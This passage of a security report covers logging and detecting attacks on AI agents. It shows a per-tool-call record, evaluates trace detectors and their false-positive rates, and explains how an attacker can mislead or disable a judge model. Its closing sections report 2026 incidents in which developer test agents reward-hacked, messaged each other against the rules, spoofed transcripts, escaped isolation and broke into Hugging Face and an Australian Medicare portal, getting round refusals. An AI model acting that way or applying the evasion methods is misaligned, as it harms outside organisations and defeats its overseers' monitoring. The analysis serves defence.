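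Toyoda and colleagues write that the runs confirmed their predictions for the actions they tested. That is a generous reading of the kernel results, because the table predicts that a kernel control can check tool calls and ActPlane checked none. They treat the kernel column as an upper limit that a product reaches only if it monitors the right operations. This is fair, but a buyer needs to know how the product itself performs. Their claim that combining controls adds no coverage below the kernel is also too strong. Their table shows that agent software can check programs that a gateway misses, and that a gateway that blocks direct connections can stop some that the agent software misses. The claim holds for five paths: direct operations from the agent's own process, background programs, local helpers, scheduled jobs and requests sent back by a tool server.

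The practical advice is still sound, which is to combine a record from the agent software, showing what a call meant, with one from the kernel or from EDR, showing what the machine did. The study doesn't measure whether any control makes good decisions. Most of these controls could have checked the tool call used in the bank fraud, but they might all have allowed it.

### A minimum record for each tool call

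A company that can't keep everything should at least keep one structured record per tool call. This is how the record could look for the change to the supplier's bank details:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The supplier-mail agent's own account, with its software version | Separates the agent from the clerk |
| Responsible person | The accounts manager | Someone to call, who can stop the agent |
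| Session | Run of 3 March, 07:00, started by the scheduled job | Links this call to the rest of the run |
| Tool | "Update supplier record" on the finance tool server, with a hash of the tool's description | Shows whether the description has changed |
| Arguments | Supplier 118, bank account, new number ending 4471 | Shows what the agent asked for |
| Source of the input | Third email of the run, from an outside sender | Leads to the attacker's text |
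| Result | Finance system's confirmation: number ending 9020 replaced by number ending 4471 | Shows what really changed |
| Approval | None; standing permission | Shows whether a person saw the change |

Each record also needs a timestamp. The recorded result should come from the finance system or its tool server, because the agent may report its own work incorrectly.

The person responsible for an agent should have authority over it, and may not be the person named on the scheduled job. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, teams should decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. In a small company, one person may fill all these roles and will need a deputy during holidays.

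The source of the input is the hardest field to fill in. A model's own account of which text made it act is unreliable, and a hijacked model may have instructions to hide the source. But software can search everything the agent has read in the run for the values in the tool call. Here it would find the new account number in the third email and nowhere else. This fails if the attacker writes the number in words or the agent works out the value itself. In those cases, the software should list every outside source the agent had read by that point, which is less precise but still gives the analyst sources to check. Records of writes to the agent's memory need the same field, so that an analyst can trace a false note to its source.

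With these fields, the rule about bank details from the garden-tool example can look for a bank account change that came from an outside email and has no approval, without joining two logs. More elaborate detectors, which read whole traces, also depend on records like this.

### Ordinary agents that set off intruder alarms

Harmless coding agents can trigger endpoint rules that security companies wrote to catch intruders, the opposite problem from a hijacked email agent whose logs raise no alarm. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines alerts about activity that AI agents had started on customers' Windows machines, using seven days of data from June 2026. It counts how many different machines each type of alert affected.

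Credential access accounted for 56.2% of alerts from rules that block an action, followed by running suspicious code at 28.8%. Among alerts from Sophos's silent rules, which record behaviour without blocking it, 38.5% were for evading defences and 34.0% for command and control (the traffic between an intruder and a hijacked machine). Sophos gives no totals, and the shares don't show how many agents set off an alarm, so they can't serve as a false-positive rate. Sophos calls the data a first pass and says the shift is not large yet.

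Most of the credential alerts came from two rules. The one that fired more often detects programs that decrypt passwords or other credentials stored by a browser. In one case, Claude Code triggered it by using /browse, a skill in the popular GStack pack. The skill decrypts browser data so that the agent can automate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the alert was justified, since password thieves do the same thing.

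In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website. It first used certutil, a Windows certificate tool that intruders often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations, and three seconds after the last batch it switched to a different Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos notes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. Harmless agents may now share the habits at the top of Bianco's pyramid, even though those habits may still be hard for attackers to change.

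A security team has roughly three ways to deal with such alerts. The quickest is to add an exception to the detection rule. Sophos had an old rule for PowerShell (a Windows command language) that looked for formatting attackers used to lightly disguise their commands. Agents now write similar commands, so Sophos narrowed the rule, which seems reasonable because the formatting is harmless by itself. An exception for everything that Claude Code starts would be a bad mistake, because it would also cover the backdoor that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE launched through a settings file and any command from a hijacked agent.

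The team can also add context to the existing rule. EDR data usually shows which program started the command and where a download came from. In one of Sophos's cases, someone had started Claude Code with a setting that skips its permission requests, a detail worth adding to the alert. The agent's own records would help more, because an analyst could check whether a tool call matches the command and what the agent had read just before it. Setting this up takes work, and a match shows only that the agent ran the command, not that anybody wanted it to.

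A separate rule for agents is probably best for actions that are dangerous whoever starts them. The rule would still block the decryption of browser passwords, but it would alert the agent's owner as well as the SOC, and would mark the alert as urgent if the agent had just read an outside web page. Blocking makes the engineer's browser task fail, which is somewhat irritating. Sophos also stopped Cursor from writing a script into the Windows startup folder. The script's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos didn't have its contents, and an analyst in the same position has no good reason to allow it.

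### Storage, retention and secrets

Full traces can take up much more space than necessary because the agent software typically sends the model the whole conversation so far at each step. Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes of text. The finished conversation is 1 megabyte, but if the company saves every request in full, it stores the first step 200 times, the second 199 times and so on, about 100 megabytes in total. With 300 such runs a day, that is 30 gigabytes instead of 0.3. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend storage-efficient logging but don't say how to do it. Saving each new message once, with a link to the one before, would remove most of the waste without losing any information.

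The company can then keep the records for different periods, for example a year for the minimum record and 90 days for the full trace. It can keep a trace longer if an open investigation needs it. If a false note in an agent's memory outlasts the trace, the company can still use the minimum record to identify the email used to plant it, provided the mail server has kept that email.

Traces are also risky to keep. The agencies note that agents handle prompts, internal documents and API keys, and that having all this in one place attracts attackers. A full trace copies this material, often into a system that many more people can search. The supplier-mail agent's traces would contain every supplier's correspondence, including the personal details of people who don't know the agent exists.

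Software can remove secrets and personal data from a trace before saving it. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, for example, detects and redacts sensitive text. Such tools are meant to remove bank account numbers, but in this case the number is also the evidence. The company could replace it with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. An analyst could then find every record with the same account number without being able to read the number itself.

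It is better to keep passwords and API keys out of the trace in the first place. Turner describes the NCSC's suggestion of a proxy that adds the credential once a request has left the agent. Because the agent never receives the credential, it doesn't appear in the trace. The NCSC also recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime, which makes an accidental copy less useful.

This matters more if the company follows the advice to make its logs unalterable, because it then can't delete a key or a customer's details logged by mistake. It can still cancel the key, but it has no similar remedy for a customer's home address. It is therefore better to keep the full text of traces in a separate, restricted store with a fixed deletion date, and only the minimum record in the SIEM.

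## 2026: finding attacks in agent traces

A company that keeps traces soon has far more than anyone can read, so software has to select which ones an analyst sees. Researchers have tried fixed rules, baselines of normal behaviour, graphs that link each action to the inputs behind it, and a second language model that judges the first one's actions. Several of these methods catch more than 90% of the attacks in their tests, but real attacks are rare, so most alerts could still be false alarms.

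### Why a 1% false-positive rate is too high

Suppose a company's agents complete 200,000 runs a day and attackers hijack 20 of them. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless runs raises 19 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, the company would need 21 analysts on full shifts to find 19 attacks. The general formula is:

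precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the share of attacks caught, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of runs that are attacks, which is 0.0001. Precision is one half when there are as many false alerts as true ones, so f = d × p / (1 − p). That gives a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, or 19 false alerts a day. Catching all 20 attacks would barely raise precision, because the 2,000 false alerts would remain.

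A rate that low is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector raises no false alarms in n harmless runs, the usual statistical rule supports only the claim that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.0095% would take more than 31,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. Several of the tests below include a few hundred harmless runs or fewer.

### Fixed rules over sequences of tool calls

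The oldest method is a rule that reads the trace in order, remembers what has happened and alerts when a dangerous combination appears. For the garden-tool company's supplier email, it could look like this:

```
outside_text = empty list

for each entry in the run, in order:
    if the entry is a tool result from outside the company:
        add its text to outside_text

    if the entry is a request to change a supplier's bank account:
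        if the new number appears in outside_text
           and no person has approved the change:
            hold the request
            alert the accounts manager
```

The rule needs the arguments of each tool call, the text of each result and a label for the text's source. Legitimate changes of bank are rare enough that the accounts manager can phone the supplier each time.

If the rule held every unapproved change of bank account, it would also catch an account number the attacker wrote out in words, but it would require a few more phone calls. Its main weakness is that it covers only bank accounts. Somebody has to imagine each kind of harm in advance and write a rule for it, and an agent with a command shell can do harm in more ways than anyone will list.

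### Baselines of normal behaviour

A baseline replaces the list of bad sequences with a record of the agent's normal behavior. The software collects past runs that the company believes were harmless and counts how often each tool, order of calls and kind of argument appears. It then flags a new run that differs too much from those runs. A simple version might flag any step that followed the previous one in fewer than one in a thousand past runs.

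That version would miss the bank fraud, because the agent reads mail and then updates a supplier record every morning. The baseline has to record which field the agent changed. A change to a bank account number would then stand out among the usual changes to phone numbers.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) fits limits of this kind to past traces. In one test, the system learned from four fifths of the traces and was tested on the rest. It scored 95 to 97% for stopping attacks and kept 89 to 97% utility, a measure of how much legitimate work still gets done. When it had learned from every trace in the test, utility rose to 99.8%. Utility was lower with the incomplete history because some legitimate work looks abnormal when the agent hasn't done it before. If this happened to 3% of legitimate runs at the company with 200,000 runs, it would get 6,000 complaints a day. Progent, which restricts agents with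 policies based on their tools and environment, did worse in the same comparison, at 69.2% utility.

### Graphs of which input led to which action

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, add structure to a baseline. Their method uses only what a gateway can log, which is the tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order:

1. The software sorts the tools into levels. A tool on one level leads to tools on the next, and tools on the same level can run in either order.
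2. It splits each past run into short paths through these levels, so that a run with two medical referrals becomes two separate paths.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each path occurred. In the paper's example, knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral.
4. For a new run, the software checks first that it has seen each path before and then that the conditions hold. It flags the run if either check fails.

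The researchers tested this on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinics and one that handles purchase requests. For each, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar path, and the other half followed a familiar path for the wrong reason, such as a referral to an ear, nose and throat clinic for foot pain. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing runs, while DeepSeek-V3 alone caught 77.7% and 75.7%. Judging from the reported precision and accuracy, the scoring used 300 normal runs per agent, and TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal clinic runs and 7% of the normal purchasing runs.

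Without the levels, the language model merged gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology visits into one muddled rule, and the method did worse than DeepSeek-V3 alone.

In a more realistic trial, a company's own testers attacked an agent the company used to find software vulnerabilities. They hid instructions in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. This is only a detection rate, so it can't be used to calculate precision.

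TraceAegis keeps every relation it learns between tools. So if a hijacked run gets into the history, TraceAegis will treat that run's path as acceptable until somebody cleans the history and rebuilds the model.

AgentArmor, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, doesn't need to know what is usual. It tries to establish what caused each action and whether that cause deserves trust. For the supplier email, this would work as follows:

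1. A language model reads the run so far and identifies which inputs led to each new tool call and each of its arguments. It should link the new account number to the third email.
2. A registry assigns labels to tools and data: how confidential something is, and its integrity, meaning how far to trust it. The outside email has low integrity.
3. The labels spread along the links. An argument that depends on several inputs takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.
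4. Before the call runs, the software checks that confidential data isn't going somewhere less protected and that untrusted data isn't reaching a place that requires trust. The bank account field requires high integrity, so it blocks the change.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. AgentArmor reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 41% to 3%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 72%. CaMeL, a stricter system that has a model write a program for each task and tracks the data through it, blocked every attack, but its agents completed 48% of tasks. Across nine types of injection with GPT-4o, AgentArmor caught 93% of attacks, with an average false-positive rate of 2.6%.

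AgentArmor caught only 40% of attacks when the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, because it then treats the document as trusted. A stricter setting catches more of these attacks but also blocks users who want their agent to follow a document. The analysis also increased the running time to about 21 seconds. AgentArmor assumes that tools do what their specifications state, so it would not have caught postmark-mcp's extra recipient.

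The researchers first describe AgentArmor as insensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but they acknowledge in their limitations that a language model may misidentify the causes, which could allow a bypass. The second statement seems more reliable, because the whole check depends on step 1.

### Whether the graph adds anything

Zavrak's May 2026 study, which found that detectors need the contents of tool calls, also tested whether graphs improve detection. It turned each session into a graph with a node for every call. Links joined consecutive calls, and also joined a call to any later one whose arguments repeated text from its result. Three kinds of neural network designed for graphs scored between 0.891 and 0.917, on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Without the links, an ordinary neural network scored 0.896 and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.975.

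Detection evidently relied mostly on the contents. This suggests that a team should try a simple classifier on the text before building anything elaborate. It doesn't refute AgentArmor, which uses a model to judge causal links and adds trust labels.

The way of dividing the data changed the results more than the choice of network did. Researchers often shuffle all sessions and set some aside for testing, so the detector meets the same tasks in training and in the test. Zavrak compared this with a split in which the test tasks were all new:

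| What the detector sees | Same tasks in training and test | New tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and other metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Contents of calls and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

A detector that seemed to work well using only metadata had mostly learned to recognise the tasks. Buyers should ask how a vendor split its training and test data when it measured its detector's performance.

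XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacked sessions on new tasks and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. Attacks that changed only a tool's input were much harder to find. In one test, a graph network caught 37% of them, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and results. The bank fraud involved a single wrong number, so it would probably be among the harder attacks to detect. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, no simple classifier scored above 0.784. All these detectors analyze a session after it has ended, so they could help an investigation but couldn't stop the payment details from changing.

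### A second model as the judge

A language model can review a trace much as an analyst does, without a rule for every kind of harm. The software gives the model the task and the trace and prompts it for a verdict, preferably with the step where things went wrong.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to find faults in agent runs. They took successful runs, altered one step in each and had a stronger model continue from the error. This gave them 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with the original. The trained model found 82.5% of the faults, compared with 69% before training. It identified both the faulty step and what was wrong with it in 53.75% of cases, up from 5.5%. A model twice the size did slightly worse after the same training.

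Locating the faulty step would save an analyst time, but the faults in this experiment were failed tasks, wasteful loops and agents that carried on when they should have stopped, not attacks. The bank fraud contains none of these faults, because the agent efficiently follows the instructions in the email and then finishes. If the reported figures refer to the faulty runs, the precision implies that TrajAD flags roughly one normal run in six.

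In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a judge model on attacks. The training set of 80,851 examples included 35,026 synthetic traces that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from templates. Training raised the model's score on a multiple-choice security test from 43% to 74%. Del Rosario then tested whether the model could classify 30 traces, half of them harmless, as benign, suspicious or malicious.

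The judge labelled 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious (66.7%) and the other five suspicious. Of the 15 attacks, it labelled only nine malicious (60%). One harmless agent had queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which the judge flagged as data theft. It flagged another agent's disk-space check as an attempt to exhaust the machine's resources. Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks, and found that rewording the prompt did not fix the problem. The sample is tiny, but the judge labelled harmless traces malicious slightly more often than attacks, which is enough to rule it out as a detector.

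### Rules that decide what the judge reads

Having a large model audit every action costs a lot. AgentSentinel, a system from 2025, combines rules with a model that audits sensitive tool calls, and it saves money by reusing earlier decisions and limiting the number of audits. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a similar arrangement in October:

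1. Before each action, a set of rules examines it. Some rules look only at the action, such as a shell command of a certain form. Others also look at earlier steps, such as sensitive data followed by an outgoing transfer.
2. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead without an audit.
3. If one matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the task and the recent trace and calls the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
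4. One malicious or three suspicious verdicts flag the run. The software then blocks the action and stops the agent.

A model also wrote the rules. It began with one that sent every action that could change or transmit something to the auditor. Over five rounds, it revised the rules and the auditor's instructions after seeing their mistakes. The researchers accepted a revision only if it improved this score:

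J = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost)

The method therefore gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false positives. At the company with 200,000 runs, an extra point of detection catches one more attack every five days on average, while an extra point of false positives adds 2,000 alerts a day. A company that adopts the method should give false positives far more weight.

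The test used 149 recorded runs of simulated office tasks, 81 of them unsafe. An automatic check of the outcome and a model each labelled every run, and the researchers dropped runs on which the two disagreed. Dropping these runs makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier.

| Configuration | Unsafe runs flagged (of 81) | Safe runs flagged (of 68) | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
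|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 66 | 8 | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| First rules, before revision | 30 | 9 | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and instructions | 59 | 4 | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The final version used 69% fewer tokens than auditing everything but missed seven more unsafe runs. In the middle row, the first rules skipped less than a fifth of the audits, but detections fell by more than half. The auditor's poor early instructions are a more likely cause of this drop than the skipped actions, so a team might gain more from improving the instructions than from adding rules.

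Auditing everything caught ten unsafe runs that the final version missed. In five, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded only as element numbers, so no rule could match on what the agent had clicked. Another was a call that was not on the rules' keyword list. In the other five runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

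The headline detection rate of 72.8% needs correcting because the researchers counted a detection whenever Anthropic's safety filters blocked the auditor from reading a harmful trace. Fourteen of the 59 detections depended on this. Without them, the rate would be at least 55.6%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, at 5.9% on the test runs but 24.2% on a separate set of validation runs.

Results were cleaner in two simulated attacks, where the system caught all 20 attack runs, raised no alarms on 20 harmless runs and saved more than 80% of the tokens. But the harmless runs hardly ever triggered a rule, whereas agents at real companies routinely delete files and handle passwords for good reasons.

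### The measured detectors at 200,000 runs a day

The table applies the reported rates to the company with 20 attacks a day. It is not a ranking, because each test used different attacks and tasks.

| Detector and test | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentArmor, nine injection types | 93% | 2.6% | 5,200 | 0.36% |
| TraceAegis, clinic | 96.3% | about 3.3% | 6,700 | 0.29% |
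| TraceAegis, purchasing | 93.3% | about 7% | 14,000 | 0.13% |
| XGBoost, new tasks | 92.7% | 7.1% | 14,200 | 0.13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 11,800 | 0.12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 23,500 | 0.07% |
| Del Rosario's judge | 60% | 66.7% | 133,000 | 0.01% |

Even the lowest false-positive rate is more than 200 times too high for a precision of one half. Some of these detectors produce a score, so a team could set a stricter threshold and accept more missed attacks, or give analysts only the hundred highest-scoring runs each day. Both would help, but the published rates don't show how many of the 20 attacks would still reach analysts.

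Staged checks are a more promising answer. If a second detector had the same 95% and 1% rates and made its errors independently, the two together would catch 18 attacks and raise only 20 false alerts. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an unusual but safe run is likely to trigger both. In the measured case, the revised rules and the auditor together flagged four safe runs, where auditing everything had flagged eight. This halved the false alerts, far short of the hundredfold reduction that independent errors would give.

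Another option is to check only irreversible actions, such as sending money, deleting data or emailing files to a stranger. Suppose 2,000 of the 200,000 runs attempt such an action, including all 20 attacks. The original detector, with its 1% false-positive rate, would then raise 19 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so its precision would rise from 0.9% to 49%. Its false-positive rate will probably be higher on these runs, since they resemble attacks more than the rest do. None of the experiments above measured this policy separately. It would at least limit the damage from a false alarm, because the agent could continue with everything else while a person checked one action.

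### Whether results on artificial attacks carry over

Nearly all the attacks in these experiments came from researchers or their software. Zavrak's main dataset has sessions with directly altered tool inputs and results, *TraceAegis* uses small changes to normal tasks, and even the company trial used attacks by the company's own testers. The problem extends beyond detection. Hossain and colleagues graded the 85 papers in their review of agent security on four measures of quality, and real-world applicability scored lowest, averaging 2.9 out of 5.

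Synthetic attacks can make a detector look better than it is. They may contain artifacts of the program that generated them, and a detector can learn to recognise those instead of the attack. They also tend not to adapt to the defence, whereas a criminal who gets caught will try something else. Del Rosario's judge shows how badly a model trained on synthetic data can perform, though its unbalanced training set would probably have caused problems with real attacks too.

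The usual reply is to write rules about consequences rather than wording. An instruction to change a bank account alters the same database field whether it came from a researcher's template or a fraudster. AgentArmor's results give this approach some support, since its detection rate stayed between 91% and 97% across five variants of one injection. But those variants came from a public benchmark and were not designed to defeat AgentArmor. The bank account rule has no published test, so the company should try it on its own past records before relying on it.

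### What happens when the agent changes

A baseline describes an agent's past behaviour. When the company switches to a new model, adds a tool or gives the agent another task, the agent's legitimate behaviour changes and false alarms rise. An impatient team may then retrain the baseline on all recent activity, including any attack in progress.

The experiments measure parts of this problem. Zavrak's comparison of old and new tasks is the clearest warning, especially for detectors that use only metadata. Changing the model also matters. AgentArmor learns no baseline, yet its overall false-positive rate was 2% in the tests with GPT-4o and 8% with GPT-4o-mini. The *TrajAD* result is more encouraging. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a judge without any tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world, then tested it on those tasks. It detected faults almost as well as a judge trained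 on all kinds of task (a combined score of 83.1% against 83.8%), but was much worse at finding the faulty step (38% against 53%).

A company doesn't yet know how a new model normally behaves, so it can run the model on copies of old tasks and build a separate baseline from those runs. It can require approval for irreversible actions until the baseline is stable. The bank account rule doesn't have to be retrained, because it doesn't depend on the agent's usual behavior.

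### When the attacker writes to the judge

The trace that a judging model reads contains whatever the attacker sent. Suppose the hidden paragraph in the supplier's email ends with a note to auditors saying that the accounts department confirmed the new bank details by phone on Monday, so this change needs no further review. When the agent reads the email, the whole text enters the trace as a tool result. The judge later reads the note there and may accept it as evidence. The same trick fooled an injection detector in 2022, but that detector read the text in the message itself rather than in a log.

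AgentArmor is vulnerable to the same attack at an earlier point. If the paragraph causes its language model to misidentify the change as the clerk's request, the model may link the account number to the clerk's instruction. The number then gets a trusted label, and every later check works correctly but relies on that wrong label. TraceAegis also relies on a language model to check whether a run's conditions hold.

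The attacker may not need to persuade the judge, because planted text could make the provider refuse the audit. In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined, the provider refused because the task asked for screenshots "silently" every few seconds. Removing that word ended the refusals, while making the audit instructions more neutral had no effect. If the company lets unaudited actions through, a refusal disables the monitor. If it blocks them, as the researchers recommend, a stranger can stop harmless agents by emailing them such text. Blocking is still the better choice for a payment, but the company needs someone to review the held runs.

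Limiting what the judge reads can also remove evidence it needs. In this system, the auditor sees only the most recent records and shortened versions of ordinary tool results. This saves tokens and may remove some hostile text, but it can also remove the paragraph that explains why the agent acted. An attacker could exploit this by placing the instruction deep in a long web page, or by having the agent do many routine steps before the harmful one.

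One of the simulations included a deceptive insider, an agent that presented the destruction of a database as routine maintenance. The auditor caught it in all ten runs. This is useful evidence that the auditor can detect an attack behind a cover story, but the researchers call for tests with attackers who know about the monitor and tailor what they write to evade it.

For important actions, the company can base the decision on facts the attacker can't alter. The judge may assess the email, but the company should use the finance system's approval record to determine whether somebody approved the new account number. If the record shows no approval, the payment details stay as they are, even if the judge rated the email as safe.

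## June to September 2026: intrusions by developers' own agents

A detector can only catch agents it is connected to. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents more closely than that of agents being trained or tested. Some of the less closely monitored agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Most security teams had planned for hijacked agents and for attackers' own agents, but not for a developer's agent that attacks without anyone intending it to. Developers train agents by setting tasks and rewarding success, then test them with more tasks. To measure how well a model can hack, they switch off safeguards that customers' versions have and rely on an isolated environment to contain the agent. If the answer to a task is on someone else's server, breaking in may look like the quickest way to succeed. OpenAI treats this as a form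 of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer didn't intend.

The methods that providers use against abusive customers are little help here, because there is no fake account or cover story to find.

### What Hugging Face noticed

Agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, on Saturday 11 July and kept working there until Monday. The company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and a combination of signals from this process revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", so the company probably detected the intrusion on Monday or soon after.

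noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day. Of roughly 12,700 actions from Saturday to Monday, about nine in ten took place at the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it had been slower before.

In the statement, Hugging Face disclosed that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with public models, was still checking whether customer data was affected, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It recognised that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the intrusion, but it didn't know which model they used. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model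 without restrictions. In both cases it assumed that an attacker had chosen the target, and it didn't mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of a test.

Its analysts had more than 17,000 recorded events to explain. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The same problem interrupted some of Zhang and colleagues' audits. The analysts then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and finished the reconstruction in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

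### How OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at either company had realised that the intruder was OpenAI itself. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company discovered the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating a different problem. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests in OpenAI's research environment. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym, a test in which models have to write working attacks on vulnerable software. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nothing in the alert indicated that Hugging Face was involved.

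On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

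Together, these matches were stronger evidence than any one of them alone. OpenAI could connect the storage account and the stolen credentials to particular test runs, and Hugging Face could confirm that somebody had taken the same credentials from its systems. On its own, the server name in Hugging Face's records could also have come from a thief who had broken into OpenAI and was working from there.

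OpenAI had received earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared server and using the internet where the rules forbade it.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, which is a search for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, an alert followed the failure of that shared server. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and reported a flaw to its maker. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

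Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The difference between missing a sign and failing to act on it matters to a SOC. On 27 June the detector worked, and so did the investigation up to the decision. Staff may have found that decision easier because they expect hacking in a hacking test, so a port sweep can look like part of the exercise. A better rule for such tests would alert on any contact outside the machines assigned to the agent, regardless of how aggressive the agent is.

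### What the August reports added

On the same day as OpenAI's report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

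The many short-lived environments that Hugging Face had seen were separate test runs whose agents had begun to cooperate. Hugging Face had attributed them to one attacker's framework. OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

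The investigators disagreed about the agents' motive even though they had the traces. OpenAI concludes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to the test. According to noze's account of METR's reconstruction, they mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored them worked. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. OpenAI says the attempts it saw to manipulate records didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read.

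The outside review by Wijk and colleagues doesn't establish how well OpenAI responded. It covers 26 June to 13 July, a period that ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened. The account of who saw which alert, and why the tests continued, therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

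### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI then searched its older records for similar behaviour and found an intrusion that predated the one at Hugging Face. In June, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got round the refusals. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

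Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review that spanned billions of training and test runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed the public inbox for reporting security problems to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

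Staff checked that inbox once a day and began work on the email about 35 hours after it arrived. OpenAI had called the matter a "security vulnerability", although it also wrote that one of its models had used the flaw to read files. The agency's staff first checked that the flaw was real, which took until 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the case nine days after the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive a week before the company gave formal notice.

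The government had apparently not noticed the intrusion on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the investigation will also examine why. The refusals may have been the best clue available. If the portal logged them, a rule could look for a visitor who is refused several times and then fetches a file that the public pages don't link to.

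Marles at first described the agents' visits to three other Australian sites as normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the premier of New South Wales, Chris Minns, has said that an OpenAI agent accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau, whose site was one of the three.

### From the act to the notice

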